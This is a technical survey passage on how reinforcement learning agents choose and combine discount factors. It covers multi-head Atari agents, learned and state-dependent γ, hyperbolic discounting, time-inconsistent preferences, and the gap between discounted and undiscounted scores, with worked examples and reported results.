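The networks in *Gamma-Nets* (2019), called Γ-nets, take a state and any γ as inputs and output the state's value for that γ. One network can therefore replace a set of heads, though its output for a γ it has not trained on is an interpolation. In the paper's tests, the networks predict a square wave, sensor signals from a robot arm, and rewards in Atari games. All of these tests involve prediction under a given policy, so the values for different γ describe the same behaviour.

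### What the extra heads did for Atari scores

Fedus and colleagues built their Atari agents on Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Their version uses three of them: it estimates the distribution of returns instead of only the average, uses multi-step targets, and replays experience with large errors more often (prioritized replay). They ran each agent three times per game.

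Hyper-Rainbow has ten heads and acts on a weighted sum that approximates hyperbolic discounting. It beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. The improvement could come from the new way of choosing actions or from the extra training, so Fedus and colleagues also tested Multi-Rainbow, which trains the same ten heads but always acts on the one for γ = 0.99. It did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the extra prediction task, which shapes the features that all the heads share.

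On the full set of 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on 3. Of the 39 gains, 16 were below 5 per cent, and a few games changed enormously:

| Game | Rainbow | Multi-Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 11,792 | 64,985 |
| *Phoenix* | 8,979 | 23,720 |
| *Space Invaders* | 4,928 | 8,802 |
| *Q\*bert* | 19,733 | 20,817 |
| *Demon Attack* | 19,738 | 14,781 |
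| *Private Eye* | 21,591 | 889 |

Three runs per game are too few to say much about a single game. The *Seaquest* gain is also partly a recovery of lost performance, since C51, a simpler agent that adds only the distribution of returns to DQN, scored 38,243 there.

Adding the extra heads to C51 improved performance more consistently, on 9 of 10 games. But when Fedus and colleagues added prioritized replay to this Multi-C51 agent, its scores fell on *Pong*, *Venture*, *Gravitar* and *Zaxxon*. Earlier work had not considered *Venture*, but had found that prioritized replay helped on the other three.

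The likely cause is that the agent set priorities by averaging the errors of all ten heads, so heads that never choose an action had nine-tenths of the influence over what it replayed. In preliminary runs, about half as long as the full ones, prioritizing by only the error of the head for the largest γ seemed to work better.

These experiments don't include an agent with ten heads that all use γ = 0.99, so they can't separate the effect of varied horizons from the effect of having more heads. Later work by Che, Ivanovic and Pavone suggests that variety matters, since their agent did worse when all four of its networks used 0.99. Masset and colleagues also found that extra time scales improved a DQN's value estimates on a simulated moon-landing task.

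Multi-Rainbow still chooses actions using ordinary Q-values for γ = 0.99. The other nine heads change how well the network estimates those values, but not what they measure.

### Adjusting γ by its results

An agent can also use one γ at a time and change it during training, either on a fixed schedule or in response to how well the agent is doing.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver proposed one such method, meta-gradient reinforcement learning, in 2018. The agent updates its network with the current γ, then measures the updated network's error on further experience, using a second discount factor that the designer has fixed. It calculates how a slightly different γ in the update would have changed that error, and moves γ in the direction that reduces the error. The network takes γ as an input, as in *Gamma-Nets*, so that it can adapt its estimates when γ changes.

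The network's output at any moment estimates the return for the current γ, so outputs from different stages of training may measure different sums. The method still requires the designer to choose the fixed discount factor used to evaluate the updates.

Agent57 uses the score more directly, to choose from a fixed list of settings that each pair a γ with a strength for the exploration bonus. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best, picks a setting for each episode and receives that episode's undiscounted score as feedback. The network takes the setting as an input, so each output still estimates a return, including any exploration bonus, for one γ from the list. The score influences which γ the agent uses but doesn't enter the Q-values as an undiscounted sum. Because each setting also sets the strength of the exploration bonus, a high score doesn't show that its γ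 was the right one.

### A separate γ for each state

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, train a small second network that outputs a discount factor γ(s) for each state, between 0.9 and 0.999. They add it to PPO and to SAC, an algorithm that trains Q-networks together with a separate policy network and gives a bonus for varied actions. The learning target for the Q-values uses γ(s) where the constant γ used to be. Leaving out SAC's bonus, the Q-value becomes the expected value of

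r₀ + γ(s₀)r₁ + γ(s₀)γ(s₁)r₂ + …

When the discount factor γ(s) depends on the state, each reward is weighted by the product of the discount factors of all the states on the way to it. If γ(s) stays fixed and below 1, the expected sum of these weighted rewards satisfies a Bellman equation, and Wang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to this sum. It is what the expected undiscounted score would be if the episode continued from each state s with probability γ(s).

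Unlike a constant γ, γ(s) makes this imaginary risk depend on which states the agent visits. Suppose two ten-step routes lead to the same reward, the first through states where γ(s) is 0.97 and the second through states where it is 0.99. The reward is weighted by 0.74 on the first route and 0.90 on the second, so a greedy agent prefers the second, although both routes earn the same score.

Learning γ(s) is difficult because the network that outputs it can reduce the most obvious training loss, the squared error between the target r + γ(s) · V(s′) and the current estimate, simply by lowering γ(s). A lower γ(s) makes the target depend less on an uncertain estimate of the future.

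Wang and colleagues saw this happen on a navigation task with SAC. When they trained γ(s) on the squared error, it was almost the same in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. Without the extra penalties that normally keep γ(s) away from its limits, it fell to the minimum of 0.9 everywhere.

AdaGamma instead trains γ(s) to make the one-step target match a five-step return:

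( r + γ(s) · V(s′) − G )²

Here G is the discounted sum of five recorded rewards and the value of the state after them, computed with a separate reference discount. The γ network can't change G, so lowering γ(s) no longer reduces the error automatically. With this loss, γ(s) had a mean of 0.971 and a standard deviation of 0.022 on the same task.

What the learned γ(s) measures is less clear. If V were exact for the constant reference discount, the loss would be smallest when γ(s) equalled that discount in every state. So differences in γ(s) between states would reflect errors in V, or experience from older policies, more than differences in the task's own time scale.

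The overall level of γ(s) also depends on the reference. With the reference fixed at 0.98, the mean γ(s) was 0.971. In longer runs on the same task, where the reference slowly followed the average γ(s), the mean rose to 0.9989.

AdaGamma did improve results. The average rewards with SAC, over five runs, were:

| Task | γ = 0.99 | Best constant γ tested | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 27.8 | 28.0 (γ = 0.98) | 28.3 |
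| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 (γ = 0.98) | 6,908 |
| Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 (γ = 0.975) | 4,130 |

On Humanoid and Ant, a better constant γ would have provided about two-thirds of the gain. The Ant scores varied widely between runs. A simple rule that lowers γ where two Q-networks disagree reached 6,606 on Humanoid, which means that much of the benefit on Humanoid doesn't require a learned γ(s).

Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial in which SAC chose coupons for about a million customers of JD Logistics. The version with AdaGamma brought in more orders per customer than ordinary SAC, with almost the same spending on coupons.

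### Mixtures of heads and their average γ

Other methods keep a set of heads with fixed discount factors and learn how to combine them. The combined value is

Q_mix(s, a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s)Q₂(s, a) + …

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. If all heads evaluate the same policy, Q_mix gives a reward after t steps the weight w₁γ₁^t + w₂γ₂^t + … It is tempting to summarize such a mixture by its average γ, but that average is not the mixture's discount factor. An equal mixture of γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 has an average of 0.745:

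| Delay in steps | Weight in the mixture | Weight at γ = 0.745 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.183 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

A Bellman equation with a single γ requires the weight on future rewards to shrink by the same factor at every step. In the mixture, that weight is multiplied by 0.745 on the first step and by about 0.99 per step later on, so no single γ fits. If the mixing weights also change from state to state, Q_mix has a different discount curve in the next state than in the current one.

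### Weights trained on an undiscounted error

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, try to bring such a mixture close to the undiscounted score. They use ten tables of Q-values instead of a deep network, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1 whose horizons roughly double from one to the next. Every table evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, so the values describe the same behaviour. A small network sets the weights for each state, and training reduces the square of the undiscounted error

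r + Q_mix(s′, a′) − Q_mix(s, a)

averaged over the policy's next actions a′. This is the error of a Bellman equation with γ = 1. If it were zero everywhere, up to the end of the episode, Q_mix would equal the expected undiscounted score. A mixture of discounted values usually can't achieve that, so Q_mix is a compromise between the returns for ten discount factors.

A table with a small undiscounted error may still have a short horizon. For an exact table with discount factor γ, the expected error is (1 − γ) times the expected value of the next state. If a reward of 1 is 100 steps away, the error is 0.0037 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.000003 at γ = 0.9. The error is smaller at 0.9 because the distant reward barely raises the value above zero. Right before the reward, the error is smaller at 0.99 (0.01) than at 0.9 (0.1). A short-horizon table can therefore get more weight in states where the agent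 most needs a long horizon, which resembles the shortcut in AdaGamma's original loss.

Samiei and colleagues prove that their training selects the γ with the highest undiscounted score, but only under the strong assumptions that every table has converged and that the best γ has the smallest undiscounted error. An exact table for γ = 1 has no undiscounted error, so with γ = 1 among the ten values of γ, both assumptions can hold only if γ = 1 is best. Since γ = 1 wasn't among the best on any of their three tasks, the proof doesn't explain their results.

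The agent faced the tasks one after another on a grid, with 4,000 episodes each. In the foraging task, the agent collected 40 scattered rewards, and the best single horizons were 16 and 32 steps. In the goal task, it had to reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava, and horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. The last task offered 36 points that disappeared after a time limit and eight small rewards worth 4 points in total, and the best horizon was 128 steps.

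Over ten runs, the mixture's score stayed between 36 and 40 out of a possible 40. In the last task, it always collected the 36 points but often missed some of the small rewards. In five runs of that task, the weights favoured discount factors that do worse on their own. Samiei and colleagues also helped the agent adapt by resetting its exploration and learning rates at every change of task and choosing the starting learning rate for each task separately.

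### Weights set by confidence

*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) sets the weights by a formula instead of training them. Its deep version is a Double DQN with heads for γ = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. For each action, it takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest Q-value across the heads, then converts these midpoints into probabilities. When one action clearly stands out, confidence is high and the head for 0.99 gets most of the weight, while the head for 0.90 gets most of it when the actions have similar probabilities.

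With the default settings, the weights for the three heads are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 at the lowest confidence, and 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79 at the highest. The average γ ranges from about 0.91 to 0.98. Albelaihi and Altahhan report this average as a summary of the weights and say it is not the discount factor of an equivalent Bellman equation.

Each of its heads also evaluates a different policy, because each head's target uses that head's own maximum. Q_mix therefore adds up returns from three different greedy policies, and the agent may follow none of them. Q_mix is a score for ranking actions and doesn't predict the return of any one policy.

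The average γ can also mislead about which head most affects the choice of action. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Arriving after 100 steps instead of 101 raises the discounted return by 0.37 at γ = 0.99, but by only 0.00003 at γ = 0.90. Even at the lowest confidence, when the head for 0.99 has the smaller weight, it contributes about 700 times as much to the difference between the actions as the head for 0.90, if the values are exact.

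Albelaihi and Altahhan compared the deep version with other agents on three small control tasks, using ten runs of 300 episodes. They added up the rewards of all episodes, so faster learning also raises the total:

| Task | Q(γH) with Double DQN | Double DQN, γ = 0.99 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 40,476 | 38,084 | 26,851 |
| Acrobot | −34,660 | −37,900 | −35,634 |
| MountainCar | −55,185 | −59,314 | −59,112 |

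Only the MountainCar gains over these two agents were statistically significant. They were also modest, as Q(γH) averaged about 184 steps per episode and Double DQN about 198. On Acrobot, Q(γH) did far better than a schedule that raised γ from 0.80 to 0.99 and totalled −66,684.

A simpler version without a deep network gives clearer evidence about the weights. On MountainCar, it averaged 204 steps per episode over all of training, compared with 217 for the same five heads with equal weights. The gain over a single γ came mostly from faster early learning, since in the last 50 episodes the mixture averaged 136.5 steps and ordinary Q-learning with the best single γ averaged 136.2.

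## Can a Q-network value rewards hyperbolically and act on that value?

A network with several value heads can act on a weighted sum of their outputs, and Fedus and colleagues chose the weights so that the sum approximates hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discount gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where the positive constant k sets how fast the weight falls at first. Each further step removes a smaller share of the remaining weight, whereas exponential discounting removes the same share every time. Experiments suggest that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly hyperbolically.

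### Preferences that reverse with delay

Suppose a stranger offers you $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day. A hyperbolic discount with k = 0.2 per day produces both choices:

| When the $1 million arrives | Value of $1 million | Value of $1.1 million a day later |
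|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| In 5 days | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| In 365 days | 0.01351 | 0.01482 |

The preference switches when the smaller payment is five days away. Any k above 0.1 produces a similar reversal, but at a different delay.

No exponential discount can do the same. The later payment is worth 1.1γ times the earlier one at every delay, so a person makes the same choice in both cases, waiting only if γ is above 0.909. Fedus and colleagues credit Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that, of the discounts that depend only on delay, just the exponential kind keeps preferences consistent over time.

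The reversal becomes a problem near the end of the year, because someone who always discounts with k = 0.2, measuring delays from the current moment, plans today to wait for the $1.1 million but changes their mind once the smaller payment is less than five days away. Such preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan changes even though the person has learned nothing new.

### How an unknown risk gives a hyperbolic weight

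Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a hyperbolic weight can be a rational response to risk. An agent that faces a known, constant hazard rate λ survives for t steps with probability e^(−λt), which matches an ordinary discount with γ = e^(−λ). Now suppose it doesn't know λ and considers low values likelier than high ones, according to the exponential prior

p(λ) = (1/k) · e^(−λ/k)

The mean of this prior is k. To get the probability of surviving for t steps, we average e^(−λt) over all possible values of λ:

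∫₀^∞ (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

The same reasoning applies to a lender who doesn't know how likely the borrower is to default, an example in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*. The average falls slowly at long delays because the high-risk cases contribute almost nothing there, leaving mostly the low-risk ones. Other priors give other curves; for example, if every λ between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

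An agent that has survived for s steps has learned something about λ, since survival is more likely when the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, its expected hazard rate has fallen from k to k/(1+ks), and it should now give a reward t steps further on the weight

(1+ks) / (1+k(s+t))

This curve is still hyperbolic, but flatter. If k = 0.2 and the stranger's promise has stood for 365 days, $1.1 million tomorrow is worth $1.097 million now. That is more than the $1 million available today, so the person keeps to the original plan. Sozou's argument therefore supports a hyperbolic discount measured from the start, but not one that restarts with the same k every day.

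### Building the value from ordinary Q-values

Q-learning can't use a hyperbolic weight directly, because the Bellman equation multiplies all future reward by the same γ at every step. Fedus and colleagues get around this with the identity

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) · γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1)

It is Sozou's integral again, with γ = e^(−λ) as the variable. Multiplying both sides by the expected reward at step t and adding up over all t gives, for a fixed policy π,

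Q_hyp(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) · Q_γ(s, a) dγ

where Q_γ is the ordinary Q-value of π with discount factor γ. For k = 0.05, the weight function is 20γ¹⁹, so half of the weight lies above γ = 0.966 and 18 per cent lies above 0.99.

The integral has to be finite, but this is not guaranteed in a task that never ends. A reward of 1 on every step has the hyperbolic value 1 + 1/(1+k) + 1/(1+2k) + …, which grows without limit. Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a more general curve, (1 + t/β)^(−α), which comes from a gamma prior over the hazard rate. They prove that values are finite for bounded rewards when α is above 1, a condition that the plain hyperbolic curve does not meet because its α is exactly 1.

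A network has only a few heads, so it replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, which adds up the areas of rectangles under the curve:

Q_hyp(s, a) ≈ Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) · w(γᵢ) · Q_γᵢ(s, a)

According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026), Fedus and colleagues' code uses an equivalent form of the integral. The code places points xᵢ = 1 − bⁱ between 0 and 1, trains head i with γᵢ = xᵢ^k, and weights that head by xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ. The constant b is set so that the last interval ends at a chosen γ_max.

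With ten heads, the approximation is rough. For k = 0.05 and γ_max = 0.999, the heads' discount factors are 0 and nine values from 0.945 to 0.9985. Their combined weights compare with the exact curve as follows:

| Delay in steps | Exact hyperbolic weight | Weight from ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.492 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.119 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

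The head for γ = 0 holds about a third of the weight, which is why a reward only one step away loses so much value. Even so, ten heads can be enough to find the best plan. Moghimi and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with six possible targets, using three agents with different attitudes to risk. With three heads, the method found the best plan for one agent, with six heads for two, and with ten heads for all three.

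Stopping below γ = 1 causes a separate error, which remains however many heads there are. If the integral ends at γ_max, the weight on a reward t steps away becomes

γ_max^(1/k + t) / (1+kt)

Truncating the integral at γ_max multiplies the hyperbolic weight, relative to an immediate reward, by γ_max^t, so at long delays the curve falls at least as fast as an exponential one. On Atari, Fedus and colleagues used k = 0.01 and γ_max = 0.99. With these values, the truncated integral gives a reward 100 steps away 0.18 times the weight of an immediate one. An exact hyperbolic agent would give it 0.5 times the weight, and an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 would give it 0.37. Their hyperbolic Atari agent therefore discounted delayed rewards more steeply than the ordinary agent it was compared with.

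### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues tested the hyperbolic valuation itself in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i points at the end. In the hazardous version, the environment draws a hazard rate from Sozou's exponential prior with k = 0.05 at the start of each episode, and the agent may die on the way. The agent trains without the hazard, using hyperbolic discounting instead.

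The expected score of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). An agent with a single discount factor values the same path at i · γ^(i²):

| Path | Steps | Expected score | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 0.36 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 3.66 |
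| 15 | 225 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.56 |

Paths 4 and 5 tie for the best expected score, at 4/1.8 = 5/2.25 = 2.22. With γ = 0.975 the agent chooses path 4, so a single well-chosen γ is enough to make the best decision here. It still gets the values wrong, especially for long paths. Fedus and colleagues measured the average squared error over the paths, including for hyperbolic agents that assumed the wrong k:

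| Agent | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| γ = 0.975 | 0.566 |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.461 |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.253 |
| γ = 0.99 | 2.288 |
| γ = 0.75 | 2.809 |

They conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more reliable than exponential discounting even when k is wrong. That holds against most of the discount factors, but the agent with γ = 0.975 had a smaller error than two of the three hyperbolic agents with a wrong k. The advantage was also small when the form of the prior was wrong. When hazard rates were drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the γ = 0.975 agent's was 0.266.

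Accurate values matter more when some paths may be unavailable to the agent. Path 15 has a higher expected score than path 1 (1.22 against 0.95), but an exponential agent prefers it only if γ is above 0.988. Any γ above 0.984 makes the agent wrongly prefer path 6 to path 5. No single γ ranks both pairs correctly, but the hyperbolic value does.

### When the agent can change its mind

The agent in Pathworld makes one decision and cannot revise it. Most tasks require a series of decisions, and in those a correct hyperbolic value is not enough to determine what the agent should do.

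Suppose an agent with k = 0.2 can take 0.34 points at once, which ends the episode, or walk ten steps to a fork. Turning left at the fork gives 1 point on arrival, and turning right gives 1.1 points one step later. At the start, turning left is worth 1/3 = 0.333 and turning right is worth 1.1/3.2 = 0.344, so the best plan is to walk to the fork and turn right. But if the agent applies the same discount again at the fork, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.917, so it turns left.

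The Q-values may not reflect this conflict, because each head's target uses the action that is best for its own γ. Heads with γ below 0.909 use the value of turning left, and the others use the value of turning right. With exact values and the full integral, the weighted sum for walking on is 0.349, which is more than any single policy can achieve. The agent walks on, turns left, and gets less than the 0.34 it could have had at the start.

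| What the agent does about the fork | Behaviour | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Commits at the start to the best plan | Walks on and turns right | 0.344 |
| Foresees that it will turn left | Takes 0.34 points at once | 0.340 |
| Expects to turn right, then reconsiders | Walks on and turns left | 0.333 |

If the discount represents an unknown hazard, the values in the table are expected plain scores, and the committed agent does best. It also has no reason to change its plan. After it survives ten steps, its expected hazard rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.067, and turning right at the fork is worth 1.03. An agent that started at the fork should turn left, so the best action there depends on how long the agent has already survived.

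### Policies that depend on elapsed time

Schultheis and colleagues object that the values and policy in Fedus and colleagues' method depend only on the state, so the agent can't become more patient as it survives. They instead derive a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation in which both the value and the policy also depend on the time since the start, and train a neural network to solve it.

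Schultheis and colleagues tried this on two simulated problems. In one, the agent receives an income and either spends it for immediate reward or invests it for later interest. It spends at first, while the risk of an early end seems high, and invests later. In the other, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. It goes to the small reward first, collects it for a while, and then heads for the larger one. With exponential discounting, the preferred action in a given state stayed the same over time in both problems. They could also roughly recover the discount curve from the times when a simulated agent switched actions. Unlike Q-learning, which needs only experience, their method needs a known model of the environment.

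Moghimi and colleagues bring the idea to Q-networks. If d_t is the weight on a reward t steps from the start, the Bellman equation becomes

Q_t(s, a) = E[ r + (d_{t+1}/d_t) · max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′) ]

For a hyperbolic discount with k = 1, the factor d_{t+1}/d_t rises from 1/2 on the first step to 10/11 on the tenth and keeps approaching 1. This removes the contraction that makes ordinary Q-learning converge, so the exact method works backward from a known final step.

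Their Atari agent uses value heads instead. It takes the elapsed time as an input and changes the weights of the heads as the game goes on:

w_{i,t} = wᵢγᵢ^t / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼ^t

This is Bayes' rule again, since wᵢ is the starting probability of the hazard that corresponds to γᵢ, and γᵢ^t is the chance of surviving that hazard for t steps. All heads use the same next action in their targets, so they evaluate the same behaviour. In the ten-head example with k = 0.05, the three heads with the shortest horizons start with 71 per cent of the weight and fall to 7 per cent after 100 steps. After 5,000 steps, the head with the largest γ has 96 per cent of the weight, and the agent acts almost like an ordinary one with γ = 0.9985.

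Moghimi and colleagues trained this agent on 50 Atari games for 40 million frames, with three runs per game, and compared it with four others:

| Compared with | Games where the time-consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent with fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The same agent with elapsed time as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten heads, acting on the largest γ | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
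| One head, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

They attribute the gains to time consistency. The drop from 18.1 to 8.0 per cent suggests that part of the advantage comes from knowing the time. Another part may come from a longer horizon, because the changing weights soon favour high discount factors and the fixed weights never do. The agent that acts on the largest γ has a long horizon but doesn't receive the time. Without a comparison agent that has both, we can't tell how much time consistency contributes. The scores also use clipped rewards, and the tests leave out some of the games with the most delayed rewards, such as *Skiing* and *Private Eye*.

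A separate experiment was meant to show preference reversals. An investor starts with 100 units of wealth and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another for 150 at the end. With 30 periods and a later goal twice as valuable as the early one, a risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.99 bought the early goal in 27.5 per cent of simulated cases, compared with 43.8 per cent for a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05.

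This shows that the hyperbolic agent was less patient, but an exponential agent could behave the same way. Rewards arrive at only two moments, 15 periods apart, and the hyperbolic agent gives the later one 0.7 times the weight of the earlier one. An exponential agent with γ = 0.976 has the same ratio and therefore the same best policy.

### An agent that anticipates its later choices

Committing to a plan makes sense if the discount represents a hazard that the agent learns about. If the agent instead prefers rewards according to their delay from the present, its later selves will have no reason to carry out the plan. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game, as economists have long done. They look for an equilibrium, a policy that no current self can improve by changing its own action while later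 selves keep to the policy. At the fork, an agent following such a policy takes 0.34 points at once.

An equilibrium gives the agent a plan it will actually follow, although the committed agent gets a higher return measured from the start. This plan may have to be randomized, since a task with finitely many states can lack an equilibrium in which every action is certain. Cao and Wang therefore add a bonus for randomness, prove that an equilibrium then exists, and show that one remains when the bonus shrinks to zero.

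A Q-network with fixed hyperbolic weights could in principle reach such an equilibrium, but all its heads would have to use the next action that the weighted sum favours in their training targets. If training then converged to exact values, every head would evaluate the policy that the agent follows, and no single change of action would raise the weighted sum. This would satisfy Cao and Wang's condition for an equilibrium, apart from the error in approximating the hyperbolic curve.

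But training may not converge. Cao and Wang study a procedure that repeatedly evaluates the current policy and then updates it to favour actions with higher values. With strong enough discounting, the procedure converges quickly to the only equilibrium of the task with the randomness bonus. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting where there is still only one equilibrium, but the procedure ends up alternating between two other policies. Ordinary policy improvement avoids such cycles because each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state, but this isn't guaranteed when preferences are time-inconsistent.

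Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, handle both kinds of goal with a method that uses no Q-values. They distinguish two properties of a discount. A discount is multiplicative if discounting from Monday to Wednesday gives the same result as discounting from Monday to Tuesday and then from Tuesday to Wednesday. It is time-homogeneous if it depends only on the delay. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounts have both properties.

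A discount based on survival since the start is multiplicative, so a Bellman equation still holds, with values that change over time. With this discount, Ko and Huh seek the policy with the highest return from the start. With the weight 1/(1+kt), where t is reset to zero at each moment, the discount is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative, and they seek an equilibrium instead.

The method builds on Pontryagin's maximum principle, from control theory. It first trains a rough policy on simulated runs. At each decision, it simulates many continuations and measures how much a small change in the current state would change the discounted return, with discounting starting from that moment. It then chooses the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state, with that effect valued by how much it would change the return. Because the method recomputes the discount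 at every decision, it doesn't need the Bellman equation to link one moment to the next.

Ko and Huh tested the method on problems where they could compute a reference solution. In one, an investor with a hyperbolic discount decides how much to spend and how much to put into risky assets. The method's average error in the spending policy was 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the best method based on solving the equilibrium equations and 0.47 for PPO. The comparison did not include a Q-network. The method must also calculate how the return responds to small changes in the state, so it needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model that supplies those derivatives.

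## When does the best policy for the discounted sum also earn the highest undiscounted score?

Suppose an agent knows its Q-values exactly and always takes the action with the highest one, so that poor learning, too little data and changes of plan can't lower its score. If the task always ends within a fixed number of steps and the agent can tell how many are left, it earns the highest undiscounted score for every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the task, and below that point, raising γ can lower the score.

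### The metric gap in three small tasks

The metric gap, as van Seijen and colleagues define it, is

metric gap = F(π∗) − F(π_γ)

F is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards over the first h steps. π∗ is the policy with the highest F. π_γ is the policy with the highest discounted sum of rewards over an unlimited number of steps.

They compared the two policies on three grid tasks with h = 12, in which the agent collects positive objects and avoids negative ones. In task A, the agent must accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, so a high γ gives a smaller gap. Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 1 point on the second step and the reward is 5 points on the eighth. The discounted sum is then −γ + 5γ⁷, which is positive only if γ is above about 0.76. An agent with a lower γ avoids the penalty and misses the reward, so its undiscounted score is 4 points lower.

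Task B favours a low γ. It has a small reward and a large one, and 12 steps are enough for both only if the agent collects the small one first. Suppose the small reward is worth 1 point and lies 2 steps to the left, while the large one is worth 5 points and lies 6 steps to the right. The agent can collect them in two orders:

| Order | Steps needed for both | Discounted value | Points after 12 steps |
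|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward first | 10 | γ + 5γ⁹ | 6 |
| Large reward first | 14 | 5γ⁵ + γ¹³ | 5 |

For γ between 0.72 and 1, going to the large reward first gives the agent a higher discounted sum. The agent's values for this route include a point on step 14, which it never receives because it runs out of time. The result doesn't depend on the deadline, since Van Seijen and colleagues get a similar graph for task B when they count the steps the agent needs to collect everything.

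In task C, wind has a 40 per cent chance of moving the agent left on each step, whatever the agent does. The agent can pass close to a negative object or take a longer, safer detour. An intermediate γ works best, but no γ gives the highest possible undiscounted score, because the best action depends on how much time is left.

For example, suppose the detour takes 8 steps and always earns 1 point. The short route takes 4 steps and earns 1 point with a 60 per cent chance, but otherwise loses 1 point, so it earns 0.2 points on average. The agent should take the detour when it has 12 steps left, but the short route when it has 6. The wind can bring it to the same square at either time, but a policy that depends only on the agent's position has to make the same choice both times.

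A designer can remove the gap in tasks B and C by including the number of remaining steps in the state, ending the episode when that number reaches zero, and setting γ = 1. The Q-value is then the expected remaining score. A deep Q-network that takes only four recent screens as input doesn't receive the remaining time unless the game displays it, although researchers often stop test games after a fixed time.

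### Two loops and the average reward

A task that never ends has no final score, so a natural undiscounted measure is the average reward per step. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the agent has a choice only in state 0. It can go left and earn 1 point at once, or go right and earn 2 points after five steps. Both routes lead back to state 0, where the agent chooses again.

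Assume that each loop takes five steps and that the 2 points come on the fifth. Going left then earns 0.2 points per step in the long run, and going right earns 0.4. The discounted values at state 0 are

left: 1/(1 − γ⁵)

right: 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

The agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ is more than 1, so γ must be above 0.841. At γ = 0.8 it goes left every time and earns half the highest possible undiscounted score.

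This may seem to contradict an identity that links discounted values to the average reward at every γ below 1. Let d(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, V(s) the discounted value of s under that policy, and ρ the policy's average reward. Then

Σ d(s) · V(s) = ρ/(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose the agent starts in a random state drawn from d. Its state on every later step has the same distribution, so its expected reward is ρ on every step, and its expected discounted sum is ρ(1 + γ + γ² + …). The same argument works for any discount weights with a finite total, but not for the plain hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt), whose total is infinite.

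If we rank policies by this average, the order is therefore the same for every γ. The two loops have the following values at γ = 0.8:

| Steps since leaving state 0 | Value on the left loop | Value on the right loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (in state 0) | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.97 |
| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The average value over the states each policy visits is twice as high on the right loop, as the identity requires. But the greedy agent chooses using only the values in state 0, where the left loop's value is at its highest and the right loop's is at its lowest. It compares 1.49 for left with 1.22 for right and goes left.

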